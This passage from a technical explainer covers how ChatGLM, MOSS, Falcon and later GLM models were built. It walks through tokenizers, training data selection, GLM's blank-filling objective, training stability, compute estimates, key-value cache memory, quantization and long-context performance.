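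Token counts from different developers are therefore not directly comparable. The Pile has about 340 billion tokens according to Penedo and colleagues and 386 billion in the MOSS table, and different tokenizers may well account for much of the difference. The discrepancy can be far greater for Chinese. With the two vocabularies in the example, the same text could count as 100 billion tokens or more than 500 billion.

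The choice of tokenizer also affects how well a model performs. *TokSuite* (2025) trained fourteen models of about one billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English and the rest divided equally among four other languages. The models' scores differed notably, which the paper attributes to the tokenizers. Part of the effect may be indirect, because models whose tokenizers pack more text into each token were trained on more text for the same number of tokens.

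A larger vocabulary does not necessarily encode Chinese more efficiently. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a recent family of open models, reports a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens learned from 25.2 gigabytes of text. English makes up 9.9 gigabytes, Arabic 5.9, and code and structured text 4.2. The remaining 5.2 gigabytes cover Chinese and fifteen other languages. The developers chose this sample to cover Arabic well. They also added more Python and JSON, a common data format, after their first attempt used more tokens for these than other open models did.

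A large vocabulary also adds parameters, because the model stores a list of numbers for every token. If each list has 1,000 numbers, 256,000 tokens take up 256 million parameters. That would be more than a quarter of the smallest K2-Horizon model, which has 0.9 billion parameters, and is presumably why its developers gave it a vocabulary of only 64,000 tokens.

### How the GLM developers select text now

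By February 2026 the GLM team was using almost thirty times as much text as it had for ChatGLM-6B. *GLM-5* (2026) reports a total of 28.5 trillion tokens. About 27 trillion were used in the main stage of pre-training, which emphasized code and reasoning early on. A further stage used long documents and records of models carrying out multi-step tasks.

The team now selects web pages with trained classifiers, which Falcon's developers avoided. One uses sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence, and finds good pages that the standard classifiers miss. Another detects world knowledge. The team trained it on Wikipedia entries and on examples labelled by language models, and uses it to recover useful pages from medium- or low-quality material. This is meant to help with rare facts, which may appear only on badly written pages that a strict quality filter would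 remove. Labels from earlier language models therefore influence which pages the next model is trained on, and the concern of Penedo and colleagues about hidden bias applies to these labels too.

Code has become much more important since Falcon, whose pre-training data was 3% code. The GLM-5 team took new copies of the major code-hosting sites and collected more web pages containing code, which gave it 28% more code tokens after deduplication. It also corrected faulty file information in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, and identified programming languages more accurately. It trained separate classifiers for less common languages such as Scala, Swift and Lua to choose better examples. For mathematics and science, the team improved how it extracted text from web pages, books and papers.

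## Objective, size and compute of the base models

After preparing the text, developers choose what the model will predict, how many parameters it has and how many tokens it trains on. MOSS and Falcon learn to predict the next token, as GPT models do. The ChatGLM family began with a different task, in which the model fills in blanks.

### Predicting the next token and filling in blanks

For a text of $n$ tokens, next-token training minimises this loss:

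$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the token $x_t$ given only the tokens before it. Every token in the text serves as a training example. The model must not use later tokens, because they include the one it has to predict. This restricts its attention, the mechanism through which a model uses other tokens when it computes its result for one of them. In a GPT model, attention excludes all later tokens. When such a model processes "fell" in "Rain fell on the old town", it can't use "on the old town", even if a user has typed the whole sentence.

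In *GLM*, Du, Qian and colleagues (2021) proposed a task that allows attention in both directions and still teaches the model to write. Suppose that each word of the example sentence is one token and that the training program removes "on" and "old town". It replaces each passage, of any length, with a single blank marker. The model reads "Rain fell (blank) the (blank)" and fills in the blanks one token at a time. It takes them in random order, here the second before the first, but always writes from left to right within each blank.

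| Token the model reads | Position in the text | Position within the blank | Token it has to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 | |
| fell | 2 | 0 | |
| (blank) | 3 | 0 | |
| the | 4 | 0 | |
| (blank) | 5 | 0 | |
| start marker | 5 | 1 | old |
| old | 5 | 2 | town |
| town | 5 | 3 | end marker |
| start marker | 3 | 1 | on |
| on | 3 | 2 | end marker |

Each token has two positions. The first is its place in the text with the blanks, where all tokens of a missing passage share the place of their blank. The second is its place within the blank. Neither position encodes the length of the missing passage, so the model has to learn when to stop by predicting the end marker. This suits a chatbot, since nobody knows the length of an answer in advance.

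The five tokens of the damaged text can use each other in both directions, but not the passages that the model is rebuilding. Tokens in those passages can use the whole damaged text and everything the model has already filled in. To predict "on", the model can therefore draw on "Rain fell", "the" and "old town", while a GPT model would have only "Rain fell". In symbols, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p\big(s_{z_i} \mid x_{\text{damaged}},\, s_{z_1}, \ldots, s_{z_{i-1}}\big)\right]$$

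where $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ are the missing passages, $z$ is the random order in which the model fills them, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over such orders.

The missing passages are three tokens long on average, and the program keeps removing passages until at least 15% of the text is gone. A model learns little about writing long answers from filling such short gaps, so Du and colleagues also trained versions on a single gap that covers at least half of the text. If the gap is at the end, the task is almost the same as next-token prediction, except that the model reads the beginning in both directions. A chat has this form too, with the user's message as the beginning and the answer as the gap.

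On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, a GLM model with 340 million parameters averaged 77.0. BERT, a Google model that also fills in blanks but isn't suited to writing text, averaged 72.0 when it was the same size and trained on the same text. Adding the long gaps to GLM's training lowered its average to 75.7. These scores are weak evidence about chatbots, because Du and colleagues trained the models further on each task before testing them, and the models were very small by 2023 standards.

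Almazrouei and colleagues also tried alternatives to next-token prediction for Falcon. UL2, a mixture of several objectives, did not improve results on tests without examples in the prompt. They also tried a task for code in which the model fills a gap in the middle of a text. This gap-filling task did little harm to ordinary prediction, but they left it out because few others had adopted it at the time.

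### GLM-130B and bilingual training at scale

In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 130 billion parameters on the blank-filling task. They chose this size so that the model would just fit on one server with eight Nvidia A100 processors, each with 40 gigabytes of memory. Training ran from 6 May to 3 July 2022 on 96 such servers, or 768 processors, and covered 400 billion tokens, half of them Chinese.

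The team used 95% of the training tokens for filling in blanks. They removed short passages from 30% of these sequences and everything after a random point from the other 70%. If the removed endings were equally likely to be any length up to the whole sequence, the model had to predict roughly two fifths of the tokens it read, whereas a GPT model predicts all of them. The remaining 5% of the tokens came from 74 datasets of tasks with written instructions, so pre-training included an early form of instruction training. The team dropped the second position number because the attention pattern already indicates the order of tokens within a blank.

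Training GLM-130B on both Chinese and English did not obviously hurt its English. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, it scored 44.8% with five examples in the prompt, against 43.9% for GPT-3, and its score was still rising when the team's access to the hardware ran out. In Chinese, it beat ERNIE Titan 3.0, a Chinese-only model with 260 billion parameters, on all twelve datasets the team tried. However, the team did not train an English-only or Chinese-only GLM-130B for comparison, so a model with the same design might have done better in English if trained only on English text.

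The effect of two-way attention is easier to isolate. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, GLM-130B got 80.2% right and GPT-3 got 76.2%. When Zeng and colleagues restricted GLM-130B's attention to one direction, it did about as well as GPT-3. The advantage may be smaller when the prompt contains examples. On 24 varied tasks, GLM-130B scored 13.3 and GPT-3 scored 4.4 without examples, but they scored 15.1 and 13.2 with three examples. The researchers suspect that two-way attention and the instruction data both helped mainly when the prompt had no examples.

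### Which objective the later GLM models use

The model card *ChatGLM2-6B* states that the model uses the "hybrid objective function of GLM" but does not define it. The card links to the papers on GLM and GLM-130B, which were both trained to fill a mixture of short and long gaps in text, so "hybrid" most likely refers to such a mixture. The card does not give the proportions, and it is unclear whether ChatGLM2-6B was pre-trained on instruction data, as GLM-130B was.

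The evidence on whether GLM-4 (2024) was trained with blank filling is indirect. In their paper on the ChatGLM family, Zeng and colleagues do not name the objective in the sections on GLM-4's data and architecture, but they state that they extended the model's position encoding to two dimensions to fit GLM's scheme. A model that only predicts the next token has no use for a second position, which suggests that blank filling still had some part in the training. However, GLM-130B filled blanks with one position number, so the objective and the encoding don't have to go together. The paper therefore doesn't settle whether the family kept blank filling after GLM-130B.

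### Loss spikes and failing hardware

In a large training run, the loss normally falls slowly, but it can suddenly jump and may not come down again, which wastes expensive computing time. More than 30 preliminary trials of GLM-130B failed before the team found a stable design.

Part of the trouble came from the number format. The team did most calculations in FP16, a 16-bit format that can't represent anything above about 65,500. In a model of this size, some of the values that control attention exceeded that limit. BF16, another 16-bit format, covers a far wider range, but it took about 15% more memory in the team's tests, and older processors did not support it. The team wanted people with older hardware to be able to use the model, so it kept FP16 and looked for other remedies.

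One was DeepNorm, a way of rescaling the values that pass from layer to layer so that they stay within bounds. The other concerned the embedding layer, which holds the list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Zeng and colleagues noticed that a collapse usually followed a few steps after a jump in the gradient, the set of adjustments that the training program computes for the parameters, and that the embedding layer usually caused the jump. They replaced each embedding $e$ with

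$$e' = \alpha e + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{e}$$

where $\bar{e}$ has the same value as $e$, but the program treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. The model's predictions stay the same because the two parts add up to $e$. Only the first part passes the gradient on, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the embedding layer receives a tenth of its former gradient. In the final run the loss diverged just three times, late in training, and shrinking the gradient further solved the problem each time.

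Falcon's developers used BF16 and report that training was mostly stable from the start, with nine spikes across Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B. After each spike, they returned to the last saved state before it and skipped a billion tokens, a negligible part of the total. Because spikes were so easy to recover from, they accepted a fairly high learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. In hindsight, Almazrouei and colleagues think their method for choosing the rate may have produced values above the optimum. In their trial on a one-billion-parameter model, five times the lowest rate they tested gave the best result, ten times caused one small spike, and a hundred times made training collapse within 0.2 billion tokens.

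Hardware failures were also a problem for Falcon-180B, which was trained on up to 4,096 A100s. Together, that many GPUs accumulate more than 11 years of use a day. Most failures came from faulty memory, which could corrupt results without an error message. The team therefore ran large test calculations each time training started and watched for invalid numbers during training.

### Estimating the compute

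The number of operations needed for pre-training follows roughly from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

To make a prediction, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Computing the gradient takes about four more operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which are a small part of the total for sequences of about 2,000 tokens.

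For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives $6 \times 1.75 \times 10^{11} \times 3 \times 10^{11} = 3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. One petaflop/s-day is $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations, so the total is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The InstructGPT paper gives 3,640.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Estimate, operations | Estimate, petaflop/s-days | Published, petaflop/s-days |
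|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3,650 | 3,640 |
| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 0.4 trillion | 3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3,610 | |
| ChatGLM-6B | 6.2 billion | 1 trillion | 160 | 3.7 × 10²² | 430 | |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 6 billion | 1.4 trillion | 230 | 5.0 × 10²² | 580 | |
| MOSS, including CodeGen | 16 billion | 0.7 trillion | 44 | 6.7 × 10²² | 780 | 770 |
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | 1.5 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²² | 730 | 730 |
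| Falcon-40B | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 25 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2,780 | 2,800 |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 43,750 | 43,500 |

The published figure for MOSS is $6.67 \times 10^{22}$ operations, converted here to petaflop/s-days. All published totals are within about 1% of the estimates. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the developers probably used the same formula instead of measuring the work their processors did.

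Falcon-180B took about 12 times as much compute as GPT-3 and about 100 times as much as ChatGLM-6B. Compute alone indicates little about quality, though. Falcon-7B took a quarter more compute than ChatGLM2-6B, but its developers report 28.0% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while ChatGLM2-6B's developers report 45.2%. Almazrouei and colleagues suspect that their web-heavy training text contained too little technical material resembling MMLU questions.

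### Why MOSS started from CodeGen

Sun and colleagues wanted a base model for MOSS with more than 10 billion parameters, because research at the time suggested that some abilities appear only above a certain size. It also had to be small enough to fine-tune on a single server with eight A100s. They found no Chinese model that met their needs, and training one from scratch would have been slow and expensive, so they started from the parameters of CodeGen, which Salesforce had released.

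*CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 16.1 billion parameters that was trained to predict the next token in three stages, first on The Pile, then on code in six programming languages from BigQuery, and finally on Python code from BigPython. The share of Python test problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 14% after the first stage to 18% after the second and 29% after the third. The MOSS team used the third-stage version because CodeGen's training text was close to the mixture they wanted for English and code, though it lacked Chinese. Because the last stage of training used only Python, this version's English may have weakened.

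Sun and colleagues give differing accounts of how much further they trained CodeGen to make the MOSS base model. On the model's download page, they state that they trained it on another 100 billion Chinese and 20 billion English tokens, bringing the total to 700 billion. In their paper, they write that they trained the model on the whole corpus of 677 billion tokens, and that pre-training took two months on 128 A100s.

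Nvidia rates an A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 128 of them could in theory perform $2.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 60 days. No real run reaches the theoretical maximum. GLM-130B's training reached 32.5% of its hardware's theoretical maximum while running, and about 25% over the whole 60 days, including interruptions.

| | 120 billion new tokens (download page) | 677 billion new tokens (paper) |
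|---|---|---|
| Operations for the new training | 1.2 × 10²² | 6.5 × 10²² |
| Share of the theoretical maximum over 60 days | 6% | 31% |
| Days needed at GLM-130B's overall pace | 13 | 75 |
| Tokens seen, including CodeGen's training | about 700 billion | about 1,250 billion |
| Operations, including CodeGen's training | 6.7 × 10²² | 12 × 10²² |

Two months of training fits the paper's account much better than it fits a total of 120 billion tokens. At GLM-130B's pace, 120 billion tokens would have taken only about two weeks, so trial runs, interruptions or very inefficient training would have to account for the rest. This is possible for a university group training its first model of this size, but the paper does not mention it.

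The totals support the download page instead. The three datasets that CodeGen had trained on account for 577 billion tokens in the MOSS corpus. Adding 120 billion gives 697 billion, almost exactly the 700 billion the team reports, and the compute matches too. If the team had trained on the whole corpus after CodeGen's training, the model would have trained on many tokens twice and both totals would be almost twice as high. The corpus table in the paper might list all the model's training data, including CodeGen's share. But that would not explain the two months, and the published sources do not resolve the contradiction.

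The difference matters when using MOSS as evidence of what a university can afford. According to the download page, Salesforce had already done about five sixths of the pre-training, and Fudan University added about 130 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of the estimate for ChatGLM-6B. According to the paper, the university did about 750 petaflop/s-days itself.

### Small models trained long, and large models

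The same compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. GPT-3's developers chose a large model. In 2022, work on DeepMind's Chinchilla model showed that developers should increase parameters and tokens together, which led to a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. With $D = 20N$, the compute formula becomes $C \approx 120N^2$, so the optimum for GPT-3's compute would be about 51 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. Falcon-40B is close to this size and token count. Almazrouei and colleagues found that it outperformed GPT-3 on six tests with less compute, although its better-cleaned text probably also helped.

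ChatGLM-6B is far from this optimum. The same compute could have trained a model of about 18 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, and that model should have predicted text somewhat better. But it would have needed about three times as much memory, and the developers wanted their model to run on consumer graphics cards.

The 20-to-1 rule also accounts only for training compute. A model in use needs about $2N$ operations per token, so processing $3D$ tokens takes as much compute as training did. For Falcon-40B, that is three trillion tokens, which a popular service can reach. With the same training compute, the team could have trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. That model would probably have been somewhat weaker than Falcon-40B, but would have needed less than a fifth as much compute per token in use.

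Almazrouei and colleagues came to regret how they had balanced model size and training data for Falcon-40B and Falcon-180B. Both models are close to the training optimum, which makes them harder to deploy. The team had decided not to repeat any text, and when training started it didn't know how many tokens its web pages would yield. For future models it recommends at least 4 to 5 trillion tokens, and 10 to 15 trillion for the larger ones. It also cites research suggesting that a model can train on the same text up to four times with little harm, which would make these totals easier to reach.

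An experiment by the GLM team supports training small models on many tokens. In their paper on the ChatGLM family, Zeng and colleagues report that models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss performed equally well on other tasks. On some tests, including MMLU, models did better than chance only once their loss fell below a certain threshold. If this holds generally, the MOSS team's minimum of 10 billion parameters mattered less than it seemed, because a smaller model can reach the same loss with more tokens. This takes more compute, however, and at some point further tokens barely lower the loss.

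The GLM developers increased the number of tokens per parameter much further. They trained GLM-4-9B, released in June 2024, on about ten trillion tokens, or roughly 1,100 per parameter. By the same formula, this took about 6,250 petaflop/s-days, more than GPT-3, although GLM-4-9B has about a twentieth as many parameters. GLM-5 was trained on about eight times as many tokens as Falcon-180B.

Developers can also reduce running costs by using only part of a model for each token, as OpenAI does in gpt-oss-120b. The Falcon team expected this design to make models 8 to 16 times cheaper to run. Here, $N$ in the compute formula is the number of parameters used for each token, so a model's total size no longer indicates how much compute it takes to train or run.

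## Context length and the memory cost of running the models

The cost of running a chatbot depends on the length of the conversation as well as the number of parameters. The model keeps nothing between messages, so the software resends the whole conversation each time, including any document the user has pasted in. This text must fit within the context length, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. ChatGLM-6B, MOSS and Falcon all launched with a context length of 2,048 tokens (2K). MOSS had less room in practice because the sample code from Sun and colleagues puts about 150 words of standing instructions before every conversation, using roughly a tenth of the limit.

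### Why long inputs are expensive

Each layer of these models contains several attention heads. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token $t$ with the keys of all tokens up to that point, and then averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad w_{tj} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

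Here $d$ is the length of each list, known as the head dimension. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 32,768 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 2,048 tokens but requires 256 times as many comparisons. In a model with the dimensions of ChatGLM2-6B, attention adds about 4% to the number of other calculations at 2,048 tokens and about 60% at 32,768.

Memory is a bigger obstacle in training. A straightforward program writes every comparison score to the processor's main memory. For 32,768 tokens, it writes 1.07 billion scores per head, which take up 2.1 GB at two bytes each. With 32 heads, a single layer needs 69 GB, most of the memory on the larger version of Nvidia's A100.

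FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, removes the need to store this table. The program loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast memory on the chip, computes their scores there, adds the result to a running total and discards the scores. It also keeps a running sum for the denominator, so it can scale the weights correctly at the end. To compute the gradient during training, the program recalculates the scores. The result is the same apart from rounding, and memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, although the number of comparisons is unchanged.

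### The key-value cache

When a model writes an answer, it needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. Computing them afresh each time would be very wasteful, so the program stores them in the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

$$M = 2 \cdot L \cdot n_{kv} \cdot d \cdot b \cdot T$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{kv}$ the number of heads that have their own keys and values, $b$ the number of bytes per stored number and $T$ the number of tokens. The factor 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value.

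Falcon-7B has 32 layers and 71 attention heads of dimension 64, which all share one set of keys and values. At 2,048 tokens and two bytes per number, its cache of keys and values takes $2 \cdot 32 \cdot 1 \cdot 64 \cdot 2 \cdot 2048$ bytes, or about 17 MB. If every head had its own keys and values, the cache would take 71 times as much, about 1.2 GB.

THUDM's configuration file for ChatGLM-6B lists 28 layers, 32 heads and a hidden size of 4,096, so the head dimension is 128. ChatGLM2-6B has the same number of layers and heads and the same head dimension, but THUDM set the number of key-value groups to 2. The MOSS row uses the dimensions of CodeGen, the model MOSS started from.

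| Model | Layers | Sets of keys and values | Head dimension | Cache per token | Cache at 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 32 | 1 | 64 | 8 KB | 17 MB |
| Falcon-7B without sharing | 32 | 71 | 64 | 582 KB | 1.2 GB |
| ChatGLM-6B | 28 | 32 | 128 | 459 KB | 940 MB |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 28 | 2 | 128 | 29 KB | 59 MB |
| MOSS | 34 | 24 | 256 | 836 KB | 1.7 GB |

ChatGLM2-6B uses one-sixteenth as much cache memory per token as ChatGLM-6B, and its nominal context is 16 times as long. A full cache therefore takes 940 MB in both models, at 32,768 tokens for ChatGLM2-6B and 2,048 for ChatGLM-6B.

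These figures are for a single conversation. A service that handles fifty conversations on one processor stores the parameters once but needs fifty caches, so the cache often limits how many users the processor can serve.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

Multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer of Google proposed in 2019, gives all heads in a layer one shared set of keys and values, while each head keeps its own queries. Falcon-7B uses it. The larger Falcon models are too big for one processor, so the developers split each layer's heads across eight. Sharing one set of keys and values then became a problem, because either every processor keeps a copy and the copies have to stay synchronised in training, or one processor computes the set and sends it to the others.

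Almazrouei and colleagues instead gave each of the eight processors its own set of keys and values. Researchers at Google published the same idea at about the same time under the name grouped-query attention, which is now the usual term. At 2,048 tokens, this design shrinks the cache of Falcon-180B from about 10 GB to 335 MB. A single shared set would take 40 MB.

To find out how much this lowers quality, the Falcon team trained small models on The Pile with different numbers of key-value sets. The first two columns of scores are average accuracies on a broad set of tests and on three low-noise tests. The last column measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

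| Model size | Sets of keys and values | Broad set | Low-noise tests | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 | 48.5% | 42.6% | 0.908 |
| 1 billion | 8 | 48.6% | 42.8% | 0.903 |
| 1 billion | One per head | 49.2% | 43.1% | 0.895 |
| 3 billion | 1 | 52.7% | 48.6% | 0.825 |
| 3 billion | 8 | 54.6% | 50.1% | 0.819 |
| 3 billion | One per head | 54.4% | 49.8% | 0.807 |

The researchers regard a difference as very likely real if it exceeds 2.2 points on the broad set of tests, 0.8 points on the low-noise tests or 0.005 in prediction error. By this standard, using eight sets of keys and values didn't measurably reduce accuracy, although the models predicted text slightly worse. With a single set, the larger model lost 1.2 points on the low-noise tests. The comparison is somewhat biased against sharing, because models with fewer keys and values also have fewer parameters, and the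 team didn't add parameters elsewhere to compensate. In GLM-4, Zeng and colleagues did so by enlarging another part of each layer.

ChatGLM2's developers call their method multi-query attention, but with two groups it is strictly speaking grouped-query attention.

### Quantization and ordinary hardware

The parameters usually take up far more memory than the cache. At 16 bits each, ChatGLM-6B's 6.2 billion parameters need 12.4 GB. Quantization stores them in 8 or 4 bits. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the program divides the range of values in a group of parameters into equal steps and stores only the number of the nearest step. If the largest value is 0.7, the steps are numbered from −7 to 7 and are 0.1 apart. A parameter of 0.23 is stored as 2, which the program converts back to 0.2 when it needs the parameter. MOSS uses GPTQ, a more careful method that adjusts the parameters not yet rounded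 to offset the rounding errors made so far.

The loss of quality can be small. The GLM-130B team reported that 4-bit parameters lowered the model's score by 0.74 points on LAMBADA and raised it by 0.05 on MMLU. The memory figures below for ChatGLM-6B come from an early version of THUDM's *ChatGLM-6B* model card, and those for MOSS come from its download page.

| Memory needed | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
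|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B, minimum | 19 GB | 10 GB | 6 GB |
| MOSS, loading the model | 31 GB | 16 GB | 7.8 GB |
| MOSS, one question and answer (estimate) | 42 GB | 24 GB | 12 GB |
| MOSS, full 2,048 tokens | 81 GB | 46 GB | 26 GB |

ChatGLM-6B ran on consumer hardware, since 6 GB cards were common in ordinary gaming computers. MOSS needs more memory. Sun and colleagues state that at 8-bit or 4-bit precision it runs on one Nvidia 3090, a high-end gaming card with 24 GB. According to their table, this is true only for short conversations, because a full context takes more than 24 GB even at 4 bits.

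The cache explains little of this growth. MOSS needs 50 GB more memory to run at its full context length than to load, but its cache should take only 1.7 GB. The extra memory also falls to 18 GB in the 4-bit version, even though GPTQ compresses only the parameters, not the cache. Inefficient software is the most likely explanation. For example, it may have left unusable gaps in memory as the cache grew. According to the model card for *ChatGLM2-6B-32K*, a later long-context version, ChatGLM's developers changed how they store the cache to reduce such gaps, after which 32K tokens fitted in about 20 GB with 16-bit parameters.

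### What ChatGLM2 claimed

The model card *ChatGLM2-6B* credits FlashAttention for extending the base model's context from 2K to 32K tokens. The configuration file confirms that the model accepts 32,768 tokens, and FlashAttention made it feasible for the developers to train at such lengths. The card does not report how much of the training text came in sequences that long.

The developers used a context of only 8K when training ChatGLM2-6B on dialogue. This figure matters more for a chatbot, because dialogue training teaches the model to use earlier text when it answers a question. LMSYS Org's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023) accordingly treats ChatGLM2-6B as an 8K model in its comparison.

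The card also reports 42% faster inference than the first generation and attributes it to multi-query attention. A smaller cache speeds up generation because the processor reads all the parameters and the whole cache from memory for every token. For one conversation of 2,048 tokens, however, the new design reduces the amount read from about 13.3 GB to 12.5 GB, which should make the model only about 7% faster. Even with 4-bit parameters, the gain would be less than 30%. It would be larger with many simultaneous conversations, since each has its own cache. The card doesn't describe the test conditions, but it specifies "under the official implementation", so software improvements may account for much of the 42%.

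With parameters stored in 4 bits, a card with 6 GB of memory is supposed to handle 8K tokens of dialogue with ChatGLM2-6B, up from 1K with ChatGLM-6B. This is credible because ChatGLM2-6B's cache takes 235 MB for 8,192 tokens, while ChatGLM-6B's takes 470 MB for 1,024.

### Positions the model has not learned

A model may be unable to use a long text even when there is enough memory for it. One reason is how the model encodes the order of tokens. Attention by itself ignores order, so ChatGLM2 and Falcon use rotary position encoding. This method divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, the result depends on their positions only through the distance $m-n$. Some pairs rotate quickly and distinguish neighbouring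 tokens. The slowest take tens of thousands of tokens to complete a full turn, so training on short texts covers only a small part of their rotation.

Falcon's developers also considered ALiBi, which gives less weight to more distant tokens. It needs less computation than rotary encoding and works better on texts longer than those in training. On the broad tests, one-billion-parameter models scored 50.0% with rotary encoding and 49.2% with ALiBi, but three-billion-parameter models scored 54.4% with either. The team chose rotary encoding, which most large models used, and wrote faster code for it.

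A model can fail abruptly at positions beyond those it was trained on. LMSYS Org found that LLaMA, an open model from Meta trained on sequences of up to 2K tokens, answered retrieval tests perfectly below that length and almost never beyond it. Position interpolation avoids the problem by squeezing the new positions into the old range. To extend LLaMA to 16,384 tokens, LMSYS divided all positions by 8, so that token 10,000 got position 1,250 and the next one 1,250.125. The model then needed some further training to adapt to the smaller distances.

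### Nominal length and actual reading

The developers of ChatGLM2-6B admitted on the model card that it had a limited understanding of very long documents supplied in a single message. LMSYS Org measured this weakness in June 2023, within days of the model's release. ChatGLM2-6B correctly named the first topic of a long, multi-topic conversation 46% of the time at 6K tokens, and found the number on a particular line of a long list 32% of the time at 5K. Both lengths are well within the 8K context used in its dialogue training. The 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model series behind the free ChatGPT, was almost perfect on both tests. LMSYS tried to exclude answers that failed only because the model had misunderstood the instructions.

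A month later, the developers released the separate 32K version. They updated the position encoding with interpolation and extended the dialogue training to 32K as well. They had to change the encoding, which suggests that the original base model used the upper part of its range poorly. They still recommended the ordinary version for texts up to 8K.

In *LongBench*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2023) compared both versions with GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k in August 2023. The benchmark has 21 tasks, with texts averaging 6,711 words in English and 13,386 characters in Chinese. If a text exceeded a model's limit, they cut out the middle.

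| Task, score in % | ChatGLM2-6B | ChatGLM2-6B-32K | GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 25.6 | 37.6 | 45.1 |
| Questions about several documents | 16.2 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| Summaries | 21.0 | 24.8 | 23.9 |
| Finding a passage, English | 3.0 | 77.0 | 71.0 |
| Finding a passage, Chinese | 6.5 | 64.5 | 77.5 |
| Average of all six task categories | 25.7 | 41.4 | 44.7 |

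In the passage retrieval task, a model has to identify which of 30 passages a summary describes. Guessing would score 3.3%, so the ordinary ChatGLM2-6B was at chance in English and barely above it in Chinese. The Chinese texts average only 6,745 characters, which should usually fit within 8K tokens. The two versions have the same design and size, so the difference must come from the position encoding and the longer training.

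The 32K version's score also dropped less on longer texts. In a variant of the benchmark with more evenly distributed lengths, it scored 4% lower on texts of more than 8,000 words than on those below 4,000, while GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 17% lower. However, Bai and colleagues include developers of ChatGLM, and the automatic scoring counts words shared with a reference answer, which can penalise models that write longer answers.

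Some tasks don't require a long context. When given only the passages most similar to the question, about 1,400 words in total, the 32K version scored just 5% lower on document questions. The same method raised the score of Llama 2, which has a 4K limit, by 21%. Anyone short of memory could therefore get most of the benefit of a long context by searching the document first, at least for questions whose answers are in a few places.

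LongAlign, which the GLM team published in January 2024, addresses the shortage of long examples in fine-tuning. The team had another company's model write about 10,000 tasks on texts of roughly 8K to 64K tokens, and mixed them with ordinary short conversations. Examples of different lengths leave some processors idle while others finish, so the team packed several short examples into one long sequence, prevented attention between them, and corrected the loss so that each example kept its proper weight. Zeng and colleagues combined this with further extending the position encoding and more training on long texts to increase GLM-4's context length to 128K tokens. In June 2024, they reported that it scored 87.3 on LongBench-Chat, their own test of long conversations, against 87.2 for GPT-4 Turbo and 87.7 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The team's later benchmark, *LongBench v2*, uses texts of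 8,000 to two million words and emphasizes reasoning more.

### ChatGPT's lead in 2023

OpenAI offered longer contexts than the open models for most of the year. The lengths below apply to OpenAI's API, and the ChatGPT website could allow less.

| Release in 2023 | OpenAI | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-3.5-Turbo 4K, GPT-4 8K and 32K | ChatGLM-6B 2K |
| April and May | | MOSS 2K, Falcon-7B and 40B 2K |
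| June | GPT-3.5-Turbo 16K | ChatGLM2-6B 32K, with 8K in dialogue training |
| October and November | GPT-4 Turbo 128K | ChatGLM3-6B 32K |

ChatGLM2-6B overtook GPT-3.5-Turbo in stated context length in June, but retrieval tests from the same month show that this advantage meant little in practice. OpenAI has not disclosed how it extended the context length of its models.

### How later models afford long contexts

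By April 2025, OpenAI's closed models had reached a context length of about a million tokens with GPT-4.1. OpenAI's methods are visible only in its open gpt-oss models of August 2025, which have a context length of 131,072 tokens. The larger one uses grouped-query attention, with 64 query heads sharing eight sets of keys and values. In every other layer, each token can attend only to the most recent 128 tokens, so half of the layers need almost no cache. With 36 layers and a head dimension of 64, the cache for a full context takes about 4.8 GB at 16 bits per value. It would take twice as much without the 128-token limit, and 77 GB if each query head also had its own keys and values.

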